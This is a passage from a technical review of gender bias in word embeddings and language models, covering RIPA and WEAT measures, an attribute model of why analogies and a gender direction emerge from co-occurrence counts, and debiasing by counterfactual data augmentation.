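Ethayarajh and colleagues estimated the two constants in the expected score instead of measuring them. They set λ to 1, citing their earlier work and a 2017 study of SGNS vectors by Mimno and Thompson. *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, the 2017 study, found that the word vectors all point in roughly one direction and the neighbour vectors in nearly the opposite one. If each neighbour vector were a positive multiple of its word vector, as setting λ to 1 assumes, the two sets would point the same way. The derivation still holds if the neighbour vectors are λ times the word vectors plus one shift that all words share, because the shift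 disappears when "woman" is subtracted from "man". But this gives no reason to think that λ is 1.

The α value of −1 looks wrong. In the theory, α is twice the logarithm of the chance that a word has itself as a neighbour, so −1 puts that chance at 61%, and no ordinary text repeats "woman" that often. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose −1 because it brought the formula closest to the measured lengths of the difference vectors. The odd value is therefore fairly harmless, since the lengths come out about right even if α doesn't have its theoretical meaning. The scale of the text scores then depends mostly on λ.

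The amplification depends on the scale λ. If λ were 0.56 and the lengths stayed at their measured values, every text score would be 1.78 times as high. The stereotyped words would then average 0.450 in the text, the same as in the vectors, so there would be no amplification.

The neutral words are a useful check on the scale, but they don't rule this out. Their average barely changed between the text and the vectors, whereas with λ at 0.56 their text average would be 0.22 and SGNS would have nearly halved it. SGNS could do that by smoothing out chance differences in the text, even if it reproduced every real association perfectly. Some gendered words, such as "gal", are uncommon, so a random word may occur near "gal" three times and near "guy" once by chance. Because the average ignores signs, chance differences in either direction raise it.

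The comparison between stereotyped and neutral words is safer, because no value of λ changes the ratio between them. Stereotyped words are 2.0 times as gendered as neutral words in the text and 3.8 times as gendered in the vectors. SGNS therefore widened the gap, but it is uncertain whether it made stereotyped words more gendered or neutral words less so.

The choice of words could explain some of the widening. The stereotyped and gender-specific words came from analogies that a program had found in word2vec vectors, so a word was more likely to be listed if word2vec had already given it a strong gender association. The neutral words were not selected this way. The Wikipedia embedding is a different one, but it comes from the same family of algorithms, which may well exaggerate the gender associations of the same words. A list of occupations from a census would be a fairer test.

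Word2vec draws fake neighbours in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, whereas the derivation assumes plain frequency. This difference could also shift words along the gender direction. With the 3/4 power, an exact fit moves every word towards the more common member of the pair by a quarter of the logarithm of their frequency ratio. If "he" is 3.5 times as common as "she", that adds about 0.1 to the male side of the RIPA score for this pair. The shift would probably be smaller when averaged over ten pairs, but it might explain some of the movement of "doctor" and "architect".

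Most of these problems come from using word vectors where the theory needs neighbour vectors. Comparing w · (u(man) − u(woman)) with the log ratio would need neither λ nor α, because training fits those dot products to the PMI directly. The 2018 paper reports a similar comparison for word pairs drawn at random from Wikipedia. The errors were centred near zero, so SGNS didn't systematically raise or lower associations in general, and they were smaller for frequent pairs. The paper doesn't report the errors for gendered pairs separately.

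Ethayarajh and colleagues also made this comparison only for SGNS vectors. In GloVe, the expected score is harder to interpret because it includes the learned offsets of the two gendered words. The SGNS result therefore can't be applied directly to the GloVe embeddings that Brunet and colleagues studied by removing articles from the training text.

### Does the choice of gendered pair matter?

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would have a negligible effect on RIPA if the two pairs differ in the same way. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, made this replacement in the Google News vectors, and 91 of 320 professions switched gender association. "Surgeon" scored as male with "she" and "he" but as female with "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of the professions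 kept the same association for all ten word pairs.

This happens because the differences within the ten pairs point in different directions. Their average cosine with one another is 0.5, which is very high for word vectors but still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A word nearly at right angles to one pair's difference can easily fall on the opposite side of another's. Cosine scores have the same weakness, and for a given pair they mostly agree with RIPA (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

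Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the measured "bias" is an artifact of the measures. That conclusion is fair for a single word scored with a single word pair. The Wikipedia averages are more reliable because they combine ten pairs and dozens of words, but the switch in gender association for "architect" deserves less confidence. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) addresses this problem by reporting the lowest, median and highest RIPA scores for each word instead of a single score.

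### Two proofs about WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed RIPA as a replacement for WEAT and proved that WEAT can go wrong in two ways, one of which involves word frequency. Suppose a word has the same dot product, 3, with "he" and "she", and so has no gender bias by their definition. If the word's vector has length 3, and the vectors for "he" and "she" have lengths 2 and 2.5, the cosines are 3/(3 × 2) = 0.5 and 3/(3 × 2.5) = 0.4, so WEAT places the word nearer to "he". In SGNS, the squared length of a vector depends on the logarithm of the word's frequency, so an unbiased word gets equal cosines only if the two gendered words are equally common.

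Ethayarajh and colleagues worry about this more for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words than for gender. They think gendered words rarely cause trouble, because most have a counterpart of similar frequency. But "he" and "she" differ greatly in frequency in many corpora, including the New York Times. Subtracting one target set from the other, as WEAT does, doesn't fully solve the problem either. The error grows with the dot product, so a set of words that occurs more often around people of both sexes gets a larger error.

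The other proof concerns tests with one word in each set. The effect size divides the difference between two scores by their standard deviation, and the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so the result is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. This is how "door" and "curtain" could swap gender associations when the gendered words changed, with the maximum effect size both times, although the actual differences were only 0.021 and 0.071. Both tests also had a p-value of 0, but this is weak evidence because two words can be regrouped in only two ways.

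The ten WEATs that Caliskan and colleagues ran have several words in every set, so the second proof doesn't apply to them directly. The proofs also don't quite establish the paper's claim that WEAT "systematically overestimates bias", because the frequency error can shift a score in either direction. It could hide a real association as well as create a false one.

### When removing the gender direction works

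Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same mathematics to prove that, under certain conditions, subtracting each vector's component along the gender direction makes the vectors unbiased. Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to remove bias this way, but had no proof that it worked. The differences between the words in a set of pairs span a space. Once the part of w that lies in this space is removed, the new vector has a dot product of zero with m − f. If neighbour vectors are multiples of word vectors, its dot product with u(man) − u(woman) is also zero. The table reconstructed from the new vectors then gives w the same association with "man" as with "woman", as though SGNS had learned from a corpus in which the two were interchangeable.

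The original method doesn't meet the conditions, because Bolukbasi and colleagues first scaled all vectors to length 1, which destroys the link with the counts, and then removed a single principal component instead of the whole space. The guarantee also covers only the chosen pairs. Removing the difference between "man" and "woman" doesn't necessarily remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this is why stereotyped words can still cluster together after debiasing.

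A more basic limit is that the theorem assumes no reconstruction error, while the paper attributes amplification to second-order association when there is such error. An embedding that satisfied the theorem would therefore have no amplification to remove.

Debiasing also requires deciding which words to leave alone, since words like "queen" should stay female. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a classifier to extend a hand-made list of gender-specific words. The extended list included "wolf_cub" but not "godfather". Ethayarajh and colleagues instead computed a second direction from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife", and debiased a word only if it leaned further along that direction than along the ordinary gender direction. Among analogies with a strongly gendered first pair, their rule kept 94.9% of the appropriate ones and 36.7% of the biased ones. Using the older list did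 nearly the opposite of what was intended, keeping 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the biased ones.

### The same comparison for language models

A language model has no fixed vector for "nurse", so researchers compare counts in its training text with the text it generates or with which sentences it gives a higher probability. Thaler and colleagues found that texts generated by the base OLMo 7B model were further from an even split between men and women than the training text was. From the training text to the model's texts, the average distance from an even split rose from 37 to 43 percentage points in construction and from 30 to 35 in management. In personal care, one of the few sectors that the training text linked more with women, it fell from 8 to 2. OLMo seems to have moved occupations in general towards men, which strengthens male stereotypes and weakens female ones,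 whereas SGNS made "nurse" and "housekeeper" more female.

Further training reversed this, and the final version of the model wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. The data for that training don't fully explain the reversal. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. The model also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers were more balanced than the rejected ones (an imbalance of 12.8% against 20.4%) but still skewed male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that training the model away from the rejected answers may have pushed it past an even balance. They also prompted the base model with unfinished sentences and the later versions with questions, so part of the difference could come from the prompts.

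*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found a similar mismatch in speech translation models. It compared the gender the models chose for each term with the gender that was more frequent for that term in their training data. None of the models closely followed the counts for individual terms. The data leaned male overall, and the models seem to have learned a broad preference for masculine forms.

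Yahia and colleagues compared the training text and the model sentence by sentence. For a pair such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", they calculated how much higher the PMI of "Italy" was with one adjective than with the other in the training text. Then they checked whether the model preferred the sentence with the stronger association. In OLMo 2 and Pythia, another family of models with public training data, the model's preferences had no relationship with the text's associations before training. The relationship became significant on both test collections by training step 2,000 and remained fairly stable afterwards, even after they controlled for word frequency and sentence length. So the models learn very early which stereotypes are stronger in the text. But as with the census comparisons, a correlation can't measure amplification.

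The relationship may also depend on the size of the model. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) studied 199 pairs of a category and a feature, from "lemons" and "yellow" to "men" and "childish". It measured how readily Pythia and OLMo 3 models completed a phrase such as "Men are" with the expected feature. This measure correlated positively with PMI in the training text only in the larger models. Only 16 of the pairs were gender stereotypes from an existing collection, and the test is harder than the one by Yahia and colleagues, since the feature competes with every other possible next word, not just its opposite.

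Even a model that computes a new vector for each sentence can keep an association from training when the sentence contradicts it. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch version of BERT, an older language model, from scratch and gave it sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The vector for the profession often stayed on the male side despite the "she". *Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that context can also create an association that the sentence doesn't assert. When an object or activity associated with women merely appeared in a scene, nine language models guessed that the person described was female 34.8% of the time, up from 14.2%. Across all the concepts tested, the shift was 73% as large as when the person was directly involved with the concept.

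## Why word counts produce a gender direction

No rule in word2vec or GloVe makes "king" and "queen" differ in the same way as "man" and "woman", yet the vector differences for the two pairs point in roughly the same direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured bias along that direction without explaining why it exists. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives it from a simple model of co-occurrence counts. The paper doesn't study stereotypes, but its model shows which associations survive when an algorithm compresses the counts. This may help explain why "nurse" is so much more female in SGNS vectors than in direct counts.

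### Words as lists of attributes

In the model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or male, royal or common, singular or plural. Each attribute has the value +1 or −1. Words with the same value co-occur more often than chance, and words with different values co-occur less often. The main assumption is that every attribute has this effect independently of the others, so the effects multiply:

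co-occurrences of i and j / number expected by chance = factor for attribute 1 × factor for attribute 2 × ...

In the simplest version, where both values of an attribute are equally common, the factor is 1 + s if the two words have the same value and 1 − s if they have different values. The strength of the attribute, s, is between 0 and 1.

PMI is the logarithm of the left-hand side, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Each term of the sum takes only two values, so it can be written as a constant plus γ × a × b, where a and b are the two words' values and γ is half the difference between log(1 + s) and log(1 − s). Adding up the terms gives

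PMI(i, j) = δ + γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂ + ...

Apart from the constant δ, this is a dot product. If each word gets the vector (√γ₁a₁, √γ₂a₂, ...), the dot products reproduce the whole table, and each attribute has its own axis. Changing a word from male to female then moves its vector by the same amount in the same direction, whatever its other attributes are, and this shared step is the gender direction.

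When an attribute is unevenly split, for example when male words are more common than female ones, the formula gains terms that depend on only one of the two words, and the main axes can become mixtures of attributes. The analogies still hold exactly, because each vector remains a linear function of the word's attribute list.

### Gender and royalty in numbers

Suppose the vocabulary is "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", all equally common, and chance alone would give 100 co-occurrences for every pair. Royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.2. "Man" and "woman" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they co-occur 100 × 1.6 × 0.8 = 128 times. The full table, with PMI in brackets, is:

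| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 192 (0.65) | 128 (0.25) | 48 (−0.73) | 32 (−1.14) |
| woman | 128 (0.25) | 192 (0.65) | 32 (−1.14) | 48 (−0.73) |
| king | 48 (−0.73) | 32 (−1.14) | 192 (0.65) | 128 (0.25) |
| queen | 32 (−1.14) | 48 (−0.73) | 128 (0.25) | 192 (0.65) |

For royalty, γ is (log 1.6 − log 0.4)/2 = 0.693, and for gender it is (log 1.2 − log 0.8)/2 = 0.203. The constant is −0.244. For "man" and "woman" the formula gives −0.244 + 0.693 − 0.203 = 0.25, as in the table. The square roots of 0.693 and 0.203 are 0.83 and 0.45, so the vectors are:

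| | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.83 | −0.45 |
| woman | −0.83 | 0.45 |
| king | 0.83 | −0.45 |
| queen | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Then "king" − "man" + "woman" is 0.83 + 0.83 − 0.83 = 0.83 for royalty and −0.45 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.45 for gender. These are exactly the values for "queen".

A one-dimensional embedding would keep only royalty, the stronger of these two axes. It would give "man" and "woman" the same vector, and the gender direction would appear only when the second axis was added.

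The logarithm is essential because, without it, multiplying out the two factors leaves an extra term for the combination of royalty and gender. That term adds an axis with "man" and "queen" on one side and "woman" and "king" on the other. On this axis "queen" is at 0.35 but "king" − "man" + "woman" is at −1.04, and the nearest word to that result is "king". With eight attributes and all 256 possible words, the raw table has 256 axes, most of them for combinations of attributes, while the PMI table has at most nine.

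Earlier theories described the counts needed for an analogy to hold. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if there is no reconstruction error, every pair in the analogy must have the same csPMI, a frequency-adjusted version of PMI. The attribute model suggests why real counts might come close to meeting such conditions. In the example, gender has the same effect in both pairs, so any female word occurs 1.5 times as often near "queen" as near "king", and 1.5 times as often near "woman" as near "man".

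### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues built embeddings directly from Wikipedia's co-occurrence table for 10,000 words, keeping only the table's strongest axes. They tested the embeddings on a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions. Accuracy rose as they added dimensions and then levelled off. Embeddings built from the logarithm of the table scored higher than those built from the table itself, as the model predicts.

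They had to add 0.01 to every entry before taking the logarithm, to avoid infinite values for pairs that never co-occur. This adjustment matters a lot. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, compared several methods on Wikipedia, also with 10,000 words and with vectors of 200 numbers:

| Method | Analogies completed correctly |
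|---|---|
| word2vec (SGNS) | 68.0% |
| Compressed table of relative deviations | 66.3% |
| Compressed PPMI table | 50.6% |
| Compressed PMI table | 8.4% |

The relative deviation is the actual count minus the count expected by chance, divided by the average of the two. It is close to PMI for ordinary pairs. If a pair occurs 1.92 times as often as chance, its PMI is 0.65 and its relative deviation is 0.63. But a pair that never co-occurs has a relative deviation of −2, while its PMI is minus infinity. Plain PMI performs badly because the compression uses most of its capacity to fit the huge negative values of rare pairs. PMI therefore works better only if those pairs are treated in some way, and the treatment that comes closest to word2vec is to use the relative deviation instead.

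The model also withstands noise. Korchinski and colleagues multiplied every entry of an artificial table by a random factor, and the PMI version still completed analogies very well when the typical change in the logarithm was about 1, which means multiplying or dividing a count by 2.7. This is because the strength of an attribute's axis grows faster with the size of the vocabulary than the strength of the noise does. The strength of an axis (its eigenvalue) measures how much of the table it accounts for. An attribute's axis has a strength of γ times the number of words, while the strongest axis from random noise with a standard deviation of 1 reaches only about twice the square root of the number of words.

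With 10,000 words, each either male or female, the gender attribute from the example would have a strength of about 2,030, compared with 200 for the noise. If only a tenth of the words were gendered and the rest neutral, the strength would fall to 203, about level with the noise. A clear gender direction therefore requires many words with a gender association, but far from all of them.

The model also doesn't need a word for every combination of attributes. Twelve attributes give 4,096 possible words. Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of them, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added some noise. Accuracy remained excellent with twelve or more dimensions.

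### Deleting the sentences with "king" and "queen"

The obvious place for an algorithm to learn how "king" relates to "queen" is in sentences that mention both. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this on three billion words of web text. For each type of relation, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a known pair and trained a new CBOW embedding on the rest. In a harsher version, they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, so "king" could no longer appear with "woman" either. Two of the relations involve gender:

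| Training text | Family words | Male and female words |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 91.1% | 48.0% |
| Without sentences that contain both words of a pair | 85.0% | 42.8% |
| Without sentences that contain any two listed words | 69.8% | 38.6% |

The harsher version removed 2.8 million sentences for the family words, and accuracy stayed above three-quarters of its original level. On Wikipedia, accuracy fell less, from 78.1% to 72.3%. Chiang and colleagues also replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one word of the pair, to keep the words about as frequent as before, and got similar results.

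The rule against repeating a word from the question inflates all these percentages, but it applied both before and after the deletions, so it can't explain why the percentages changed so little.

Accuracy fell more for other relations. For the world's capitals, it dropped from 49.4% to 31.3%. For the question "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to ...", Barcelona and Valencia now ranked ahead of Madrid. The vectors still separated cities from countries and placed Spanish cities near Spain, because much of the remaining text reflected those patterns. But they had partly lost the information about which Spanish city is the capital, which is a fact about one pair of words.

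According to Korchinski and colleagues, the gender analogies survive because the table is so large. If each word in a 10,000-word vocabulary has one counterpart of the other gender, only 10,000 of the table's 100 million cells pair a word with its counterpart. They prove that, in a large enough vocabulary, resetting all of these cells to chance leaves the main axes unchanged. When they erased these cells from the Wikipedia table, accuracy also fell only slightly. Erasing cells was a milder test than deleting sentences, which also removes the other words in those sentences.

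The four-word example shows why co-occurrences within the pairs matter so little. Its gender axis has strength 4 × 0.203 = 0.81. Resetting "man"–"woman" and "king"–"queen" to 100 co-occurrences raises the strength to 1.06. If anything, sentences that mention a king and a queen together make the two vectors more alike. The vectors differ because the two words appear with different words elsewhere in the text.

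### What this implies for "nurse"

The rest of the argument about stereotypes is inference, because none of these experiments measured them. It starts from a general property of the axes. A word's position on an axis is a sum over the whole vocabulary:

position of "nurse" = sum of [PMI("nurse", word) × position of that word] / strength of the axis

If 1,000 words have equally strong gender associations, "she" and "he" contribute two terms out of 1,000. "Midwife", "maternity", "sister" and hundreds of others contribute the rest. Word2vec and GloVe give frequent pairs more weight, so in practice the pronouns count for more than that. If "nurse" shares enough contexts with female words, it ends up on the female side even if it never appears near "she" in the text. This fits the finding by Brunet and colleagues that some of the articles with the most influence on the science and arts score contained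 none of the science or arts words.

This explains why a stereotype gets into the vectors and why it would be hard to remove by deleting a few kinds of sentence, but not why the vectors would amplify it. In the pure attribute model, the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, apart from the constant, so "nurse" would be as female in the vectors as in the counts. Dropping random noise wouldn't explain amplification either, because it would make some words more gendered and others less, with no reason for stereotyped words to move further from neutral as a group.

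Amplification can happen when attributes overlap. Suppose that gender and caring are equally strong attributes, and that caring words in the vocabulary tend to be female ("mother", "midwife"). If each word is a vector (gender, caring), "she" is (1, 0), "he" is (−1, 0) and "nurse" is (0, 1). The dot product of "nurse" with either pronoun is zero, so it has no direct association with gender.

Because the two attributes overlap, the strongest axis of the table is their sum, and a weaker axis separates them. An embedding that keeps only the strongest axis places "she" and "nurse" at 0.71 and "he" at −0.71, so "nurse" has a dot product of 0.5 with "she" and −0.5 with "he". Adding the second axis makes both dot products zero. The more closely two attributes coincide across the vocabulary, the weaker the axis that separates them. At a correlation of 0.9, that axis is one nineteenth as strong as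 the strongest one.

This is one way compression could turn a weak direct association into a strong one, as Ethayarajh and colleagues measured for "nurse". The embedding keeps the pattern that many words share and loses the detail that "nurse" departs from it.

### The effect of the number of dimensions

If this mechanism matters in practice, embeddings with fewer dimensions should be more stereotyped. Karkada and colleagues show in the 2025 paper why the number of dimensions determines which patterns an embedding contains. They simplified the SGNS loss enough to derive formulas for the whole course of training. Starting from very small random vectors, the simplified algorithm learns the axes of the relative-deviation table one at a time, strongest first, and weaker axes take longer to learn. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Full word2vec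 behaves similarly, although its axes mix slightly as they develop.

On Wikipedia, the first three axes correspond to the broad topics of biography, government and geography. By the hundredth axis, the nearest words have no apparent topic in common. Relations such as the one between a verb's past tense and its participle depend on a handful of the stronger axes. Adding dimensions captures more of a relation at first, but then mostly adds noise. The predicted vector for the fourth word of an analogy then moves further from the correct word's vector, but accuracy often doesn't fall because all the other words have moved apart too. A high analogy score therefore doesn't guarantee that the vectors have a clean gender direction.

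Direct evidence on bias is mixed. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* trained skip-gram on the same Wikipedia sample with different numbers of dimensions and found that the average gender score of professions fell steeply as the number of dimensions grew. This drop may not be the predicted effect, because the score is an average of absolute cosines, which shrinks with dimension even for random vectors, from about 0.10 with 64 dimensions to 0.05 with 256. The ranking of the professions was unstable in small embeddings and stabilized from about 128 dimensions, which suggests that representing the finer differences between jobs takes more dimensions.

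Rai (2023), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, used English Wikipedia to compare word2vec and fastText with two models that compute a new vector for a word in each context. Bias changed significantly with the number of dimensions, but in no consistent direction. So the overlap of attributes is a possible cause of amplification, but the prediction that smaller embeddings are more biased currently has no firm support.

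### Months, plants and language models

Gender suits the model well because most gendered words are either male or female. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year. How often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove from this that the months' vectors must lie on a closed loop, which looks like a circle when plotted along its two strongest axes. They find such circles in both word embeddings and language models.

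They then repeated the deletion test with months, erasing all co-occurrences between them from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words and building vectors of 1,000 numbers from what was left. The months still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the calendar can be recovered from words that aren't months. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months restored the order, but adding the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" did not. This is better evidence for the shared-pattern explanation than the gender analogies alone, because it shows which other words carry the information.

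Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same reasoning to categories within categories. WordNet is a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words that are close in WordNet co-occur more often. They prove that the strongest axes should then separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones, such as birds and fish. They confirm this order in word2vec-style embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model, uses to predict the next word.

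For stereotypes, this order would mean that a compressed embedding captures what broad kind of word "nurse" is before it captures how "nurse" differs from other words of that kind. This is again an inference, since neither paper tested occupations, and Nava and Wyart say their theory doesn't yet cover the training of language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction (2025)* begins to address that gap by analysing a simplified model of next-word prediction, in which concepts also emerge as the main axes of the training statistics.

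### Where real text departs from the model

The independence assumption implies that every male–female pair differs by the same vector. In the Google News embedding, however, the difference vectors of the ten usual pairs have an average cosine of only 0.5 with one another. If each difference is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the pair, a cosine of 0.5 means that the two parts are about equally long. If the specific parts are also unrelated to one another, averaging the ten differences would cancel most of them, and the result would have a cosine of about 0.95 with the shared direction. This may be why *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment (2020)* found roughly one important gender direction in ten pairs from Wikipedia.

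Some of the peculiar parts come from words with several meanings. Korchinski and colleagues give the example of "bank", which can be a business, the side of a river or a verb. Karkada and colleagues left "May", which is also a verb, out of the circle of months in their deletion test. "Queen" is also a chess piece, a rock band and a bee, and the contexts for those meanings have nothing to do with women.

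Attributes also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Writers may mention a queen's marriage and children more often than a king's, by a different margin than for other women and men. Stereotypes are interactions of the same sort. If newspapers describe female and male scientists differently, and the difference isn't the same for novelists, then the effect of gender depends on the profession and no single direction can represent it.

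Occupations fit the yes-or-no scheme badly. "Nurse" falls between a female word like "queen" and a neutral one like "table". Korchinski and colleagues add a third, neutral value in an appendix and find that the main axes barely change. But a job that leans three-quarters of the way towards women would need a gender attribute that varies by degree, as season does for "ski".

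## Swapping men and women in the training text

If hundreds of words help put "nurse" on the female side, deleting a few kinds of sentence won't move it far. Some researchers have therefore swapped the sex of the people in half of a corpus, turning "he" into "she" and "she" into "he", and trained the same algorithm on the result. Any stereotype that comes from how the text treats men and women should disappear. Any that remains must come from words the swap missed, from the algorithm or from the measure.

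Such an experiment needs a measure of bias that doesn't rely on "he" and "she", since those are the words it balances. Researchers had developed one while testing an earlier method for reducing bias.

### What stays when the gender direction is gone

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg examined two embeddings meant to be free of gender bias. One was the Google News embedding after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from words that should be neutral. The other was a 2018 variant of GloVe by Zhao and colleagues, which pushes gender information into the last number of each vector during training so that users can drop that number.

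For each embedding, Gonen and Goldberg picked the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the version without debiasing, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They used a standard clustering program to sort the debiased vectors of these words into two groups and checked how well the groups matched the words' original lean. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and used it to predict the lean of the other 4,000. For each profession, they counted the male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the profession's original gender score.

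| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the right cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words the classifier gets right | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows.

Much of the bias survives because removing the gender direction changes the similarity between words very little. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.50, and each has a component of 0.20 along the gender direction. Removing that component lowers their dot product by 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, and the new cosine is 0.46/0.96, or 0.48. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still about as close as before to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a good indicator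 of bias, but that most of the bias lies in the distances between supposedly neutral words. They consider this the greater danger in practice, because a program that sorts résumés could learn to mark down one female-leaning word and then mark down others like it, even if "she" never appears.

Some of the surviving structure may not be gender bias. The most female words in the Google News embedding included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite", and the most male words included "rookie", "training_camp", "teammates" and "knee_surgery". Sports words would form a cluster even if newspapers covered as many sportswomen as sportsmen, so the clusters show how much of the old grouping remains without showing how much of it was due to gender. A more specific result is that male and female first names still differed in their closeness to career and family words, to mathematics and arts words, and to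 science and arts words, although the last difference was barely significant on Google News (p = 0.047).

### Adding a mirror image of the text

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), Lu, Wu and colleagues proposed counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the text instead of the vectors. A program copies the corpus, replaces every gendered word in the copy with its partner from a list ("he" with "she", "king" with "queen"), and adds the copy to the original.

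In the four-sentence corpus, this adds sentences such as "The nurse said he slept" and "The doctor said she slept". The rows for the two pronouns become identical:

| | the | thanked | said | slept | nurse | doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| he | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An algorithm that learns only from these balanced counts cannot recover which pronoun originally appeared more often near "nurse". Chance may place "nurse" slightly closer to one pronoun in a single training run, but over many runs it should be closer to "he" as often as to "she". This holds however strongly the algorithm amplifies associations, because there is no imbalance to amplify. So if a stereotype keeps its original direction after a swap, the most likely explanation is that the swap was incomplete.

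The embedding still captures gender because the program swaps all the gendered words in a sentence together, which keeps "he" with "his" and "she" with "her". Only the neutral words should end up midway between the male and female words.

Lu and colleagues tested this on programs that work out who a pronoun refers to, rather than on embeddings alone. They measured how differently the programs scored "he" and "she" as references to an occupation. In one program that kept adjusting its word vectors during training, the average gap fell by 68% with the augmented text, but by only 15% when training started from debiased vectors and used the original text. Lu and colleagues concluded that the program had relearned the bias from the text.

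### Tom the executive

Swapping every gendered word produces nonsense such as "Elizabeth ... he ... king", so Lu and colleagues preferred a version that leaves a gendered word alone if it refers to a named person. When they tested both on a small language model, their preferred version reduced the gender gap by only 46%, compared with 85% for swapping every word.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, illustrate the problem with "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "He" refers to Tom, the copy repeats the sentence unchanged. The corpus then has two sentences linking "he" with "executive" and still none linking "she" with it.

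The harm comes from the sentences that the swap changes, since doubling a count doesn't by itself strengthen an association when the rest of the corpus doubles too. Suppose a corpus contains "he" 1,000 times and "she" 300 times, and that 300 of the "he"s and 100 of the "she"s refer to named people. "Executive" occurs near "he" ten times and near "she" once, and each time the pronoun refers to a named person.

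| | Original | Copy added, named people unchanged | Copy added, everyone swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| "she" | 300 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| "executive" near "he" | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| "executive" near "she" | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Rate for "he" ÷ rate for "she" | 3.0 | 7.3 | 1.0 |

"She" becomes much more common everywhere except near "executive", so "executive" stands out as more male than before.

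Hall Maudslay and colleagues made two changes. One was counterfactual data substitution, which swaps the gendered words in a random half of the documents instead of adding a swapped copy. In duplicated text almost every word occurs an even number of times, and they thought it safer to give the algorithm something closer to natural text. Swapping whole documents also keeps each one consistent. They write that substitution at least doesn't reinforce the link between "he" and "executive" when names stay unchanged. In the example it does reinforce the link, because on average it halves each count in the middle column, so the ratio is still 7.3.

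Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped first names, a change they call the names intervention. They took the 2,500 most frequent first names of each sex from US Social Security records and paired them. Pairing by frequency alone could match "John" with "Taylor", a name that both sexes use, and men called Taylor would then become Johns. Pairing only by how strongly a name belongs to one sex could match "James" with "Sybil", but there are so many Jameses that "Sybil" would then appear mostly in contexts written about men and replace "James" as a male-sounding name. They therefore plotted each name by how many men and how many women had it, and used an algorithm to find the pairs with the smallest total distance. Another program identified names in the text, so that "Rose" was swapped only when it referred to a person.

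### Results on news and Wikipedia

The team trained the CBOW form of word2vec on Gigaword, a large collection of news text, and on Wikipedia. These are the WEAT effect sizes for two tests that use words such as "he" and "sister":

| Treatment | Gigaword, maths and arts | Gigaword, science and arts | Wikipedia, maths and arts | Wikipedia, science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
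| Copy added, all listed words swapped | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Copy added, named people unchanged | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Copy added, names swapped too | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Half the documents swapped, with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Gender direction removed from the vectors | −0.73 | 0.31 | 1.28 | 1.36 |

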